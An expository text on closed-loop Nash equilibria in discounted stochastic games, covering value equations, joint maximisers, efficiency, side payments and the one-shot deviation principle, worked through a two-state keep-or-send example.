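# Closed-loop Nash equilibria in discounted stochastic games

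## Stochastic games, strategies and discounted payoffs

A stochastic game models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a shared world that changes in response to their actions. At each stage, the players choose actions, which together with the current state determine each player's payoff at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. In a fishery, for example, the state is the size of the fish stock, each boat decides how much to catch, and the combined catch affects both this year's incomes and next year's stock. Each player cares about its own payoffs over the whole course of play, so it has to weigh its current payoff against the value of the states that may follow, which depends on what the other players will do there. The standard solution is a closed-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy responds to the current state and no player gains by changing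 its strategy alone.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In it, two players move from position to position with probabilities that both of them influence, and whatever one wins the other loses. According to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015), this was the first general dynamic model of a game. Later work extended it to any number of players, with payoffs that need not conflict. Many authors call these games Markov games, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and actions.

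### The parts of the model

In the finite version, which Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, set out in full generality, a stochastic game consists of

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set S of states;
- for each player i and each state s, a finite set Aᵢ(s) of actions available to that player in that state;
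- stage payoffs rᵢ(s, a), the amount player i receives when the state is s and the players choose the action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one action for each player;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after the players choose a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which a payoff loses weight with each stage of delay.

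Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, describes the order of events within a stage. Everyone knows the current state. Each player picks an action, the whole action profile becomes public, the players receive their stage payoffs, and chance selects the next state according to p. Then the next stage begins. The payoffs and transition probabilities are the same at every visit to a state, whatever the date. (Models in which they change with the date exist too, but they are a different subject.)

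Several better-known models are special cases of stochastic games. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent planning under uncertainty. If every player has only one action in each state, the game reduces to a Markov chain, a random sequence of states. A game with a single state is an ordinary game that the same players repeat forever. In turn-based games, which Hansen and Nie call perfect information games, only one player has more than one action in any given state.

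### Histories and strategies

By stage t, the players have seen the history (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ), which lists all states and action profiles so far and ends with the current state. A pure strategy assigns one available action to every possible history. Players may also randomise. A mixed action is a probability distribution over the actions available in a state, such as left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. A behavioural strategy assigns a mixed action to every history.

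A player can also randomize just once, by drawing a pure strategy before play starts and following it from then on. The lottery over pure strategies is called a mixed strategy. Sorin invokes a theorem of Harold Kuhn, which applies because each player remembers everything it knew and did. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that produces the same probabilities over the course of play, whatever the opponents do, and the reverse also holds. Neyman gives the translation in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. After a history h, the behavioural strategy plays action a with the probability that a pure strategy drawn from the lottery picks a next, given that the pure strategy is consistent with h.

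General strategies are hard to work with because the number of histories grows without limit. A stationary strategy depends on the history only through the current state, so it consists of one mixed action for each state, which the player uses whenever play is in that state. A Markov strategy may depend on the stage number as well as the state. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

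Write xᵢ(aᵢ | s) for the probability with which player i's stationary strategy selects action aᵢ in state s. The players randomise independently, so a stationary strategy profile, meaning one stationary strategy for each player, selects the action profile a with probability

x(a | s) = x₁(a₁ | s) × x₂(a₂ | s) × … × xₙ(aₙ | s).

Once such a profile is in place, the sequence of states is a Markov chain, and this is what makes payoffs easy to calculate.

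### The discounted payoff

Suppose play starts in state s and the players follow some strategy profile. Player i's discounted payoff is the expected sum

Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + γ² rᵢ(s₃, a₃) + … ], with s₁ = s.

The expectation averages over the players' randomising and the random transitions. The payoff at stage t has weight γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 3/4, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.75 at stage 2 and about 0.32 at stage 5.

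The sum has infinitely many terms, and discounting is what keeps it finite. If no stage payoff is larger than M in absolute value, the total cannot exceed

M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ),

which is 4M when γ = 3/4. Without discounting, a player who earns 1 at every stage and a player who earns 3 at every stage both have an infinite total, so totals no longer separate good strategies from bad ones. Long-run averages are an alternative, but they bring their own trouble: as Neyman notes, the average payoff over the first T stages need not approach any limit as T grows.

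Discounting also limits how much distant stages can affect payoffs. If two strategy profiles agree on the first t stages, their payoffs differ by at most 2γᵗM/(1 − γ). At γ = 3/4, the stages after the twentieth together carry about 0.3 per cent of the total weight.

Instead of a discount factor, Shapley's own model had a positive probability that the game would end at every stage, whatever actions the players chose. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) works through the resulting bound, using the same geometric series as before: if the chance of ending is never below some number q, the expected total is at most M/q. If the game ends with probability 1 − γ after every stage, it reaches stage t with probability γᵗ⁻¹, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum above. One can therefore read γ as either impatience or the probability of another stage. Shapley's model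 is slightly more general in that the chance of ending may vary with the state and the actions.

Authors use different conventions, which can make published numbers look inconsistent. Hansen and Nie, like Neyman and Sorin, multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, so that the weights add up to 1 and the payoff is a weighted average of stage payoffs instead of a total. Because 1 − γ is a positive constant, this doesn't change which of two strategies a player prefers. Notation also differs, with Neyman writing the discount factor as β and Sorin writing it as 1 − λ.

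### The recursive equation

For a stationary profile nobody has to add up an infinite series. Start in state s and separate the first stage from the rest. With probability x(a | s) the players choose a, and player i receives rᵢ(s, a). Every later payoff carries at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves a discounted sum that begins at stage 2 with full weight. Now suppose the state at stage 2 is s′. The players use the same rules from there as they would in a fresh game starting in s′, since their strategies look only at the state and the transition probabilities ignore the date. The expected value of the remaining sum is therefore Vᵢ(s′). Averaging over action profiles and next states gives

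Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ x(a | s) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ].

The number Vᵢ(s′) on the right is player i's continuation value at s′, the expected discounted payoff it will collect from that state onward.

There is one such equation for each state, and for a fixed profile they are all linear in the unknown values. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the profile, and let r be the column of player i's expected stage payoffs. The equations then read V = r + γPV, or (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. Neyman shows that they always have exactly one solution. Multiply I − γP by the finite sum I + γP + γ²P² + … + γᵏPᵏ. Nearly everything cancels and I − γᵏ⁺¹Pᵏ⁺¹ remains, which approaches I as k grows, because the entries of a power of P are probabilities and the factor γᵏ⁺¹ shrinks to zero. Hence I − γP has an inverse,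 namely the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, and

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability of being in s′ t stages after starting in s. The same entry of the inverse is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ when starting in s, with each visit discounted according to when it happens.

For a fixed state s and given continuation values, the square bracket in the recursive equation assigns each player a payoff for every action profile. These payoffs define an ordinary game, called the one-stage game at s. In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin uses it as the basic tool for the whole theory.

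Before Shapley introduced his model, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point for one-shot games as a profile of mixed strategies in which each player's strategy maximises that player's own payoff given the others' strategies. He proved that every finite game has at least one. Some games have no equilibrium unless players can randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

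### The keep-or-send game

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, contains a very small stochastic game that illustrates these definitions. We call it the keep-or-send game, after its two actions. It has two players and two states, with γ = 3/4. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 decides in state 2. Keeping leaves the state unchanged, and sending moves play to the other state. All transitions are deterministic.

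| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both players receive a payoff at every stage, including stages when the other player decides. The game has only one stationary equilibrium, in which both players randomise.

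Even in this game, general strategies can be much more complex than stationary ones. From a given starting state, there are 1,024 possible histories by stage 11, and 512 of them end in state 1. A general strategy for player 1 can set a different probability of sending after each of those 512 histories, while a stationary strategy uses the same probability whenever the game is in state 1.

Take the profile in which player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. It is easiest to begin with state 2, since play never leaves it. Each stage there pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, so the recursive equations are

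V₁(2) = 3 + (3/4) V₁(2) and V₂(2) = 1 + (3/4) V₂(2).

Subtracting three quarters of the value from both sides leaves V₁(2)/4 = 3 and V₂(2)/4 = 1, so V₁(2) = 12 and V₂(2) = 4. Player 1's value of 12 equals the bound M/(1 − γ) with M = 3, so no player can get a larger total in this game.

From state 1, player 1 sends at once. That stage pays 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and play continues from state 2 with one stage of delay:

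V₁(1) = 0 + (3/4) × 12 = 9 and V₂(1) = 3 + (3/4) × 4 = 6.

The matrix formula gives the same answer. Under this profile the next state is always 2, so both rows of P are (0, 1), and the inverse of I − γP has rows (1, 3) and (0, 4). Starting from state 1, play visits state 1 once, with weight 1, and then stays in state 2, with a total discounted weight of 3. Player 1 earns 1 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9, and player 2 earns 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Under Hansen and Nie's convention, which multiplies payoffs by 1 − γ = 1/4, the values from state 1 are 2.25 and 1.5, and those from state 2 are 3 and 1.

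Randomising adds only an average to the calculation. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin at every visit to state 1 and sends on heads, while player 2 still always keeps. The values from state 2 remain 12 and 4, because player 1 has no decision to make there. From state 1 the equations become

V₁(1) = ½ [1 + (3/4) V₁(1)] + ½ [0 + (3/4) × 12],

V₂(1) = ½ [0 + (3/4) V₂(1)] + ½ [3 + (3/4) × 4],

with solutions V₁(1) = 8 and V₂(1) = 4.8.

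## Why no single joint strategy is best for every player

A finite discounted game with a single player is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard theorem that such a process always has a stationary strategy that never randomises and earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the starting state. The counterpart for several players would be a strategy profile that gives every player at least as much as any other profile. Few games have one, because the profile that is best for one player is usually not best for another.

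### What a joint maximiser is

Write Vᵢ(s; σ) for player i's discounted payoff when play starts in state s and the players follow the profile σ. A profile σ* is a joint maximiser if

Vᵢ(s; σ*) ≥ Vᵢ(s; σ) for every player i, every state s and every profile σ.

A joint maximiser σ* gives every player at least as much as any other profile, including profiles that use memory of the past and those in which several players switch strategy together. If only one player deviates from σ*, the result is one of these other profiles, so that player cannot gain. Every joint maximiser is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If a game has two joint maximisers, each gives every player at least as much as the other, so each player receives the same payoff from both.

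A joint strategy that is best for every player is called a "global optimal point" in the literature on learning in games. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that a learning method converges if, for instance, every one-stage game that arises during learning has such a point and the players use its payoffs in their updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such conditions restrictive, and a rough calculation supports that. Suppose two players have three actions each, and the payoffs in the nine cells are independent random draws from one continuous distribution. The chance that player 1's best cell is also player 2's best is 1/9. With three players there are 27 cells, and the chance that all three favour the same one is (1/27)², or 1 in 729. Real payoffs are not independent draws, and players with similar interests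 will agree more often.

### Payoffs as vectors

From a given starting state, a profile gives each player a payoff, and these payoffs form a vector. Vectors are usually compared entry by entry, so one payoff vector is at least as good as another if each of its entries is at least as large. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to a single decision-maker with several kinds of cost. The vector (9, 6) is better than (4, 0), but the order is only partial because neither of (9, 6) and (0, 7) is at least as good as the other.

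A partial order can still have a best element, so partial ordering alone doesn't rule out a joint strategy that is best for every player. Roijers and colleagues point out that even in a single-player problem, strategies are only partly ordered when compared from all starting states at once, since one strategy may do better from state 1 and another from state 2. The player can still find a strategy that is best from every state by choosing the best action in each state separately. Several players, however, may disagree about which action profile is best in a given state, and then no combination of choices across states will satisfy them all.

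To find out where they disagree, let Bᵢ(s) be the most that player i could get from state s if it chose everybody's strategy. With that much control, player i faces a Markov decision process, so its best payoffs satisfy

Bᵢ(s) = maxₐ [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Bᵢ(s′) ].

The list (B₁(s), …, Bₙ(s)) is the vector of individual maxima. A joint maximiser is a profile that attains this vector from every state. It exists exactly when each state has an action profile that attains the maximum on the right for all players at once. If the players always choose such action profiles, each player i gets Bᵢ(s) from every state s. If some state has no such action profile, at least one player gets less than its maximum from that state, whatever the players choose there.

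### The conflict in the keep-or-send game

The keep-or-send game has four stationary profiles without randomisation. Each pair below lists player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Payoffs from state 1 | Payoffs from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | (4, 0) | (12, 4) |
| keeps | sends | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| sends | keeps | (9, 6) | (12, 4) |
| sends | sends | (0, 48/7) | (0, 36/7) |

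Start in state 1. Player 1 can get at most 9, and only if it sends immediately and player 2 then keeps for ever. Waiting one stage before sending would give it 1 + (3/4) × 9 = 7.75. Player 2 earns 3 every time player 1 sends, so it does best if play keeps coming back to state 1. If both always send, player 2 collects 3 at every second stage, for a total of

3 + (9/16) × 3 + (9/16)² × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 9/16) = 48/7,

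or about 6.86.

Starting from state 1, the most player 1 can get is therefore 9 and the most player 2 can get is 48/7, but no strategy profile gives both players their maximum. Player 1 gets 9 only if player 2 always keeps, which leaves player 2 with 6. Randomised or history-dependent strategies don't change this, because any positive probability that player 2 sends play back brings player 1 below 9.

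The equation for Bᵢ shows that the players disagree only in state 2. In state 1, both want player 1 to send. In state 2, player 1 wants player 2 to keep, because keeping is worth 12 to player 1 and sending is worth at most 6.75. Player 2 slightly prefers to send, because sending is worth 36/7 to it and keeping once, then sending again, is worth 34/7.

### Missing maxima, efficient profiles and weighted sums

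A game can lack a joint maximiser even when no players' interests conflict. Suppose a lone player names a positive whole number k and receives 1 − 1/k. The payoff can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals it, so no strategy attains the supremum. Finite discounted games don't have this problem, because maximising any one player's payoff over all joint strategies is a finite Markov decision process, which always has an optimal strategy. In the keep-or-send game, both players' maxima exist, but they require different behaviour from player 2.

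Pareto efficiency is a weaker requirement than joint maximisation, which requires a profile to give every player at least as much as any alternative does. From a given starting state, a profile is Pareto efficient if no other profile gives every player at least as much and some player more. From state 1, the profiles with payoffs (9, 6) and (0, 48/7) are both efficient, but the profile in which player 1 keeps for ever, with payoffs (4, 0), is not.

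One way to find efficient profiles is to choose a positive weight wᵢ for each player and maximise the weighted sum w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ. Any profile that maximises it is efficient, because a profile that gave one player more and nobody less would have a larger sum. Chen and Shi (2022), in *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, also allow zero weights, but then a maximising profile can be inefficient. For example, if player 2 has weight zero and the possible payoffs are (5, 0) and (5, 3), both maximise the sum, although (5, 0) is inefficient. Chen and Shi treat an economic model of climate change with twelve world regions as a dynamic game, and look at the efficient policies for two groups, developed and developing regions. In their simulations, neither group's welfare changed drastically from one efficient policy to another, so the choice of weights made little difference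 there.

A finite game always has a profile that maximises a given weighted sum. Since all players share the discount factor γ, the sum is simply the discounted payoff of one imaginary player whose stage payoff is w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. The single-player theorem applies, so for fixed weights one stationary profile is optimal from every starting state. (If the players had different discount factors, the more patient ones would count for relatively more at later stages, and the best profile could change with the date.)

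However, the profile that maximizes the weighted sum can depend on the weights. In the keep-or-send game, give player 1 weight 1 and player 2 weight w. From state 1, the weighted sum is 9 + 6w if player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, and 48w/7 if both send. The two are equal at w = 10.5. Player 2 should keep below that weight and send above it. The threshold is the same from state 2, where the sums are 12 + 4w and 36w/7, although the payoffs depend on the starting state.

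If the players let the weights depend on where play starts, a single stationary profile may not work for every starting state. Suppose they choose w = 1 for play that starts in state 1 and w = 20 for play that starts in state 2. The first weight requires player 2 to choose keep in state 2, and the second requires player 2 to choose send there, so no stationary profile can satisfy both. Feinstein and colleagues construct a similar two-state example. They pick an attainable cost vector for each starting state and show that no single policy without memory of the past produces both vectors.

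At w = 10.5, randomised profiles are optimal too. If player 1 always sends and player 2 tosses a fair coin at every visit to state 2 to decide whether to keep, the payoffs from state 1 are 36/11 and 72/11, or about 3.27 and 6.55. With the weights doubled to avoid fractions, the weighted sum is 2 × 36/11 + 21 × 72/11 = 144, the same as for (9, 6) and (0, 48/7), so this profile is also efficient. Other probabilities of keeping give the other efficient payoffs on the line between those two points.

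None of these profiles is stable if the players act separately. When player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 2 can raise its payoff from 6 to 48/7 by sending back every time. But player 1 then prefers to keep, as Zinkevich and colleagues observe, which raises its own payoff from 0 to 4. If player 2 tosses a coin instead, it would still do better by always sending back. In this game, no stationary profile that maximises a positively weighted sum of the players' payoffs from state 1 is an equilibrium, and the one stationary equilibrium is inefficient. A profile with memory can be an equilibrium. If player 1 sends at first but keeps for ever once player 2 has sent play back, player 2 does better to keep.

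### When a joint maximiser does exist

One joint strategy can be best for every player, most clearly when all players receive identical payoffs. The players then share one Markov decision process, and any optimal strategy for it, split into one part for each player, maximises every player's payoff.

Players whose payoffs differ still rank all strategy profiles in the same order if each player's stage payoff is an increasing affine function of a common payoff r. That is, rᵢ = αᵢr + βᵢ, where αᵢ > 0 and both constants are the same in all states. Discounting and summing gives Vᵢ = αᵢV + βᵢ/(1 − γ), so every player's value increases with V. For example, suppose we change the keep-or-send game so that player 2 always receives twice player 1's stage payoff plus 1. Then V₂ = 2V₁ + 4. From state 1, the payoffs are (9, 22) if player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, (4, 12) if player 1 keeps, and (0, 4)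 if both send.

Players can rank the outcomes of single stages in the same way and still prefer different joint strategies. Suppose player 2 receives 0, 2.5 or 3 when player 1 receives 0, 1 or 3, respectively. Player 2 would now like player 1 to keep for ever, which is worth 2.5 × 4 = 10 to player 2, while sending and then keeping in state 2 is worth only 9. Player 1 wants to send, because the same two plans are worth 4 and 9 to it. The players disagree because player 2's stage payoffs are not an affine function of player 1's, which changes how much a good stage later is worth compared with a fair one now.

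A joint maximiser can also exist by coincidence. If player 2's payoff for keeping in state 2 were 2 instead of 1, then sending in state 1 and keeping in state 2 would give (9, 9) from state 1 and would be best for both players, although their payoffs are not affine functions of one another. This profile would be best for both players whenever the payoff for keeping was at least 9/7. In a zero-sum game, however, one player's maximum is the other's minimum, so a joint maximiser exists only if all profiles give the same payoffs.

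Even where joint maximisers exist, the players may fail to reach one. If two players each get 1 for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise, then both choosing left and both choosing right are joint maximisers, but the players may not choose the same side. Aiming for a joint maximiser can be risky even when it is unique. Suppose two players get 9 each if both choose A and 7 each if both choose B, while a player who chooses A against B gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both do best if both choose A, but a player who doubts that the other will choose A may prefer the safer B. Talking beforehand might not remove the doubt. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes an argument by Robert Aumann that applies here. On this argument, each player wants the other to choose A whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise to choose A is no evidence of its plans.

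### From no joint maximiser to Nash equilibrium

Authors often move from the lack of a joint maximiser to Nash equilibrium in one step. Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo (2018), in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games*, first describe a stochastic game as an optimisation problem with one objective per player. They then write that, since there might be no policy that maximises every agent's objective, they will rely on Nash equilibrium. Written out in full, the argument needs more premises:

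1. Each player wants the highest discounted payoff for itself.
2. In general, no profile gives every player its highest payoff.
3. The players choose their strategies separately, and nothing forces a player to carry out a strategy it has agreed to.
4. Each player correctly expects what the others will do.
5. A player who could earn more with a different strategy, given those expectations, will switch to it.

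The players can therefore settle only on a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The reason to use Nash equilibrium is that the players choose separately and can't be held to an agreement. The absence of a joint maximiser isn't enough to justify it, because one could then just as well ask for an efficient profile or the maximum of some weighted sum. Where a joint maximiser does exist, it is a Nash equilibrium anyway. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues do assume that players choose separately, since they describe their games as noncooperative and have each agent maximise its return given the other agents' policies, but their one-sentence version of the argument leaves this out.

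The premise that players have correct expectations is the hardest to defend, because a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the argument gives players no reason to expect one rather than another. Bab and Brafman (2008) note that in general stochastic games it isn't clear which behaviour to call optimal, even when one knows how the environment works and which strategies are available to the other players. They add that researchers designing learning algorithms had therefore concentrated on games with a single equilibrium, or with equilibria that all have the same value.

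### Side payments and binding agreements

One objection is that people often make binding agreements and pay each other to cooperate. If payments are possible, the players could maximise the sum of their payoffs and then divide it, which would give them a shared aim.

In the keep-or-send game, suppose player 1 must pay player 2 one unit at every stage in which player 2 keeps. Keeping in state 2 now gives each player a payoff of 2 per stage, so sending in state 1 and keeping in state 2 yields (6, 9) from state 1. This profile is a joint maximiser of the modified game. Any payment above 2/7 makes player 2 prefer to keep.

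In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023) develop a general scheme in which the players choose, in each state, the action profile with the highest total of stage payoffs and discounted continuation values. Transfers that add up to zero then bring each player to a value calculated in advance. With two players, player 1 receives half the highest attainable total plus half the value of a zero-sum game in which player 1 tries to maximise its payoff minus player 2's, and player 2 tries to minimise this difference. Player 2 receives the rest of the total.

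From state 1 of the keep-or-send game, the players' highest combined payoff is 15. The value of the zero-sum game is 4, because player 1 can keep forever and finish 4 ahead of player 2. The scheme therefore gives player 1 (15 + 4)/2 = 9.5, and player 2 gets the remaining 5.5. To reach this split, player 2 pays 2.375 when player 1 sends, and player 1 pays 0.625 at every stage in which player 2 keeps. Player 1's 9.5 is more than the 9 it could get at most without transfers.

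Both arrangements lead to the same actions and a total of 15, but one divides it 6 to 9 and the other 9.5 to 5.5. Maximising the sum determines what the players do but not how they divide the total. The scheme also assumes that payoffs are transferable one for one, so that the amount one player gives up equals the amount the other gains. Money between firms may come close to this, but a player whose payoff is its own health or safety can't simply transfer some of it to another player.

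The players also need someone to enforce the payments. Once player 1 has sent, player 2 has its 3 units and would rather not hand over 2.375 of them. An agreement without payments also needs enforcement. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, a binding contract restricts the actions its parties may take afterwards. A contract that removed player 2's option to send would leave both players better off than in their stationary equilibrium, but player 2 would want to break it as soon as play reached state 2. *Biological trade and markets* points out that conventional economics usually assumes complete contracts that parties can enforce at no cost, and that cooperative game theory assumes efficiency from the outset.

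Even perfect enforcement may not lead to an efficient result, because players can use commitments against each other. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares two one-shot games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

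Geffner and colleagues' second game is a version of Chicken, where each driver either swerves or goes straight. The highest total payoff is 3, reached when player 1 swerves and gets 1 while player 2 goes straight and gets 2. If player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. Suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 20 if player 1 swerves while player 2 goes straight. Going straight is then better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 swerves. Player 1 never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls from 3 to 2. Geffner and colleagues credit Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie with the general result that such contracts can make every equilibrium inefficient, even in games that had an efficient equilibrium without them.

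Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to let players promise only small, capped amounts in each round, and to continue to another round only if everyone agrees. A player who tries to exploit the others can then do little damage before they stop and fall back on an equilibrium that is worse for that player. For any finite one-shot game with a non-degenerate equilibrium, this procedure can reach every division of the maximum total payoff that makes all players better off than in that equilibrium. This theorem doesn't cover stochastic games. It also relies on equilibrium reasoning, since the players decide separately what to promise and whether to continue, and Geffner and colleagues predict these choices by looking for an equilibrium of the larger game that includes the promises.

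## What a closed-loop Nash equilibrium is

The condition that no player gains by changing only its own strategy amounts to a set of inequalities. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of all players except i. A profile σ* is a Nash equilibrium of a discounted stochastic game if

Vᵢ(s; σ*) ≥ Vᵢ(s; τᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ) for every player i, every state s and every strategy τᵢ of player i.

Unlike the condition for a joint maximiser, this one compares σ* only with profiles in which a single player has changed strategy.

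The equilibrium is closed-loop if players following σ* choose actions based on the current state, and it is a stationary equilibrium if their strategies are also stationary. These restrictions apply only to σ*. In *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, He and Sun (2017) let a deviating player use any strategy, including one that depends on the whole history, as do Hansen and Nie. If no player can gain more than ε by deviating, the profile is an ε-equilibrium.

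### One starting state or all of them

Some authors require the inequality only for play that starts in one given state. This condition is weaker because a strategy may prescribe anything in states that play never reaches.

In the keep-or-send game, suppose player 1 always keeps and player 2 always sends. From state 1, player 1 earns 4. It can't do better by sending, because player 2 would send play straight back. Player 2 earns 0 whatever it does, since play never reaches state 2. So the profile is an equilibrium for play that starts in state 1. But if play started in state 2, player 2 would get 0 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it would not want to carry out the threat that deters player 1 from sending.

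If play starts in state 2, there is a similar equilibrium in which both players always keep. Play stays in state 2, so player 1 gets 12 and player 2 gets 4. If player 2 sent instead, player 1 would then keep for ever and player 2 would get 0. The same profile is not an equilibrium from state 1, because there player 1 gets 9 by sending and only 4 by keeping. Each starting state thus has its own deterministic equilibrium, but no deterministic stationary profile is an equilibrium from both states.

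If chance picks the starting state and every state has a positive probability, the requirement is as strong as requiring an equilibrium from every state. A player who could gain from some state s could switch to the better strategy when play starts in s and keep its original strategy otherwise, which would raise its average payoff.

### Why memory doesn't help against stationary opponents

Suppose everyone except player i uses a stationary strategy. Averaging over the others' random choices gives an expected payoff and a set of transition probabilities for each of player i's actions:

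r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ x₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, a) and p̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ x₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) p(s′ | s, a),

where both sums run over the action profiles a₋ᵢ of the other players. Neither depends on the date or on past play. Player i therefore faces a Markov decision process in which the other players are simply part of the environment, a fact that Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, use in their proofs.

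For example, if player 2 tosses a fair coin at every visit to state 2, player 1 can treat state 2 as having an average payoff of 1.5 per stage, after which play returns to state 1 half the time. Starting from state 1, always sending is then worth 36/11 and always keeping is worth 4, so player 1 keeps.

*Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2014) compares a stationary profile only with stationary deviations. This restriction makes no difference, because a finite discounted Markov decision process always has an optimal stationary strategy that never randomises, so no history-dependent deviation can earn player i more than the best stationary one.

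The argument fails if the opponents have memory. If player 2's behaviour depends on whether player 1 has ever kept, player 1 can use the past to predict player 2, and player 1's best reply may have to depend on the past too.

### The one-shot deviation principle

Even stationary deviations are numerous, because a player can change its behaviour in several states at once. Fortunately, it is enough to check one state and one stage at a time. Take a stationary profile x with values Vᵢ, and let

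Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ p̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ(s′).

This is what player i expects if it plays aᵢ once in state s and then returns to its usual rule. It is also player i's expected payoff from aᵢ in the one-stage game at s when the others play their part of x.

By the one-shot deviation principle, a stationary profile x is an equilibrium exactly when, in every state s, the mixed actions that x prescribes form a Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game at s whose continuation values are the values of x.

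The condition is necessary for equilibrium. If x fails it at some state s, some player i has an action aᵢ with Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) > Vᵢ(s). Player i can play aᵢ at the first stage, return to its usual rule afterwards, and get a higher payoff starting from s, so x is not an equilibrium.

For the other direction, suppose that Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every player, state and action. Let τ be any strategy for player i, with or without memory, and let Wₜ be player i's payoff from s if it follows τ for the first t stages and then returns to its usual rule. With t = 0 it never deviates, so W₀ = Vᵢ(s). The strategies that define Wₜ and Wₜ₊₁ are the same through stage t. At stage t + 1, after any history that ends in a state s′, returning to the usual rule gives a continuation payoff of Vᵢ(s′). Following τ for one more stage before returning gives an average of the numbers Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ), none of which exceeds Vᵢ(s′).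 Hence Wₜ₊₁ ≤ Wₜ, and by induction Wₜ ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every t.

The remaining case is a player who never returns to its usual rule. The payoff from following τ forever differs from Wₜ by at most 2γᵗM/(1 − γ), where M is the largest stage payoff in absolute value. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so the player earns at most Vᵢ(s) by following τ forever, and x is an equilibrium.

The last step needs discounting. Suppose a lone player cares only about its long-run average payoff and earns 1 in each stage it works and 0 in each stage it idles. Always idling passes the one-stage test, because working for one stage leaves the average at 0, but always working would raise the average to 1.

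By the same proof, if a player can gain at most δ from a change at a single stage, then Wₜ₊₁ exceeds Wₜ by at most γᵗδ, and the total gain from any deviation is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). For example, if γ = 3/4 and no player can gain more than 0.01 from a change at a single stage, the profile is a 0.04-equilibrium.

The principle alone is not enough to find an equilibrium, because the values V define the one-stage games but also depend on the profile x. Hansen and Nie therefore treat an equilibrium as a fixed point, a pair of strategies and values in which the strategies are optimal given the values and the values result from the strategies. Existence proofs also start from this circularity.

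### The equilibrium of the keep-or-send game

For each deterministic stationary profile of the keep-or-send game, a one-stage check finds a player who wants to switch.

| Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Who gains by switching | Value of its present action | Value of switching once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | Player 1 | 4 | 9 |
| sends | keeps | Player 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| sends | sends | Player 1 | 0 | 1 |
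| keeps | sends | Player 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, for instance, keeping in state 2 gives player 2 a value of 1 + (3/4) × 4 = 4. Sending once gives 0 + (3/4) × 6 = 4.5, because player 2's value from state 1 is 6. If the player who gains by switching does so permanently, the result is the profile in the next row, and the last row leads back to the first. Zinkevich and colleagues point out that this cycle rules out every deterministic stationary equilibrium.

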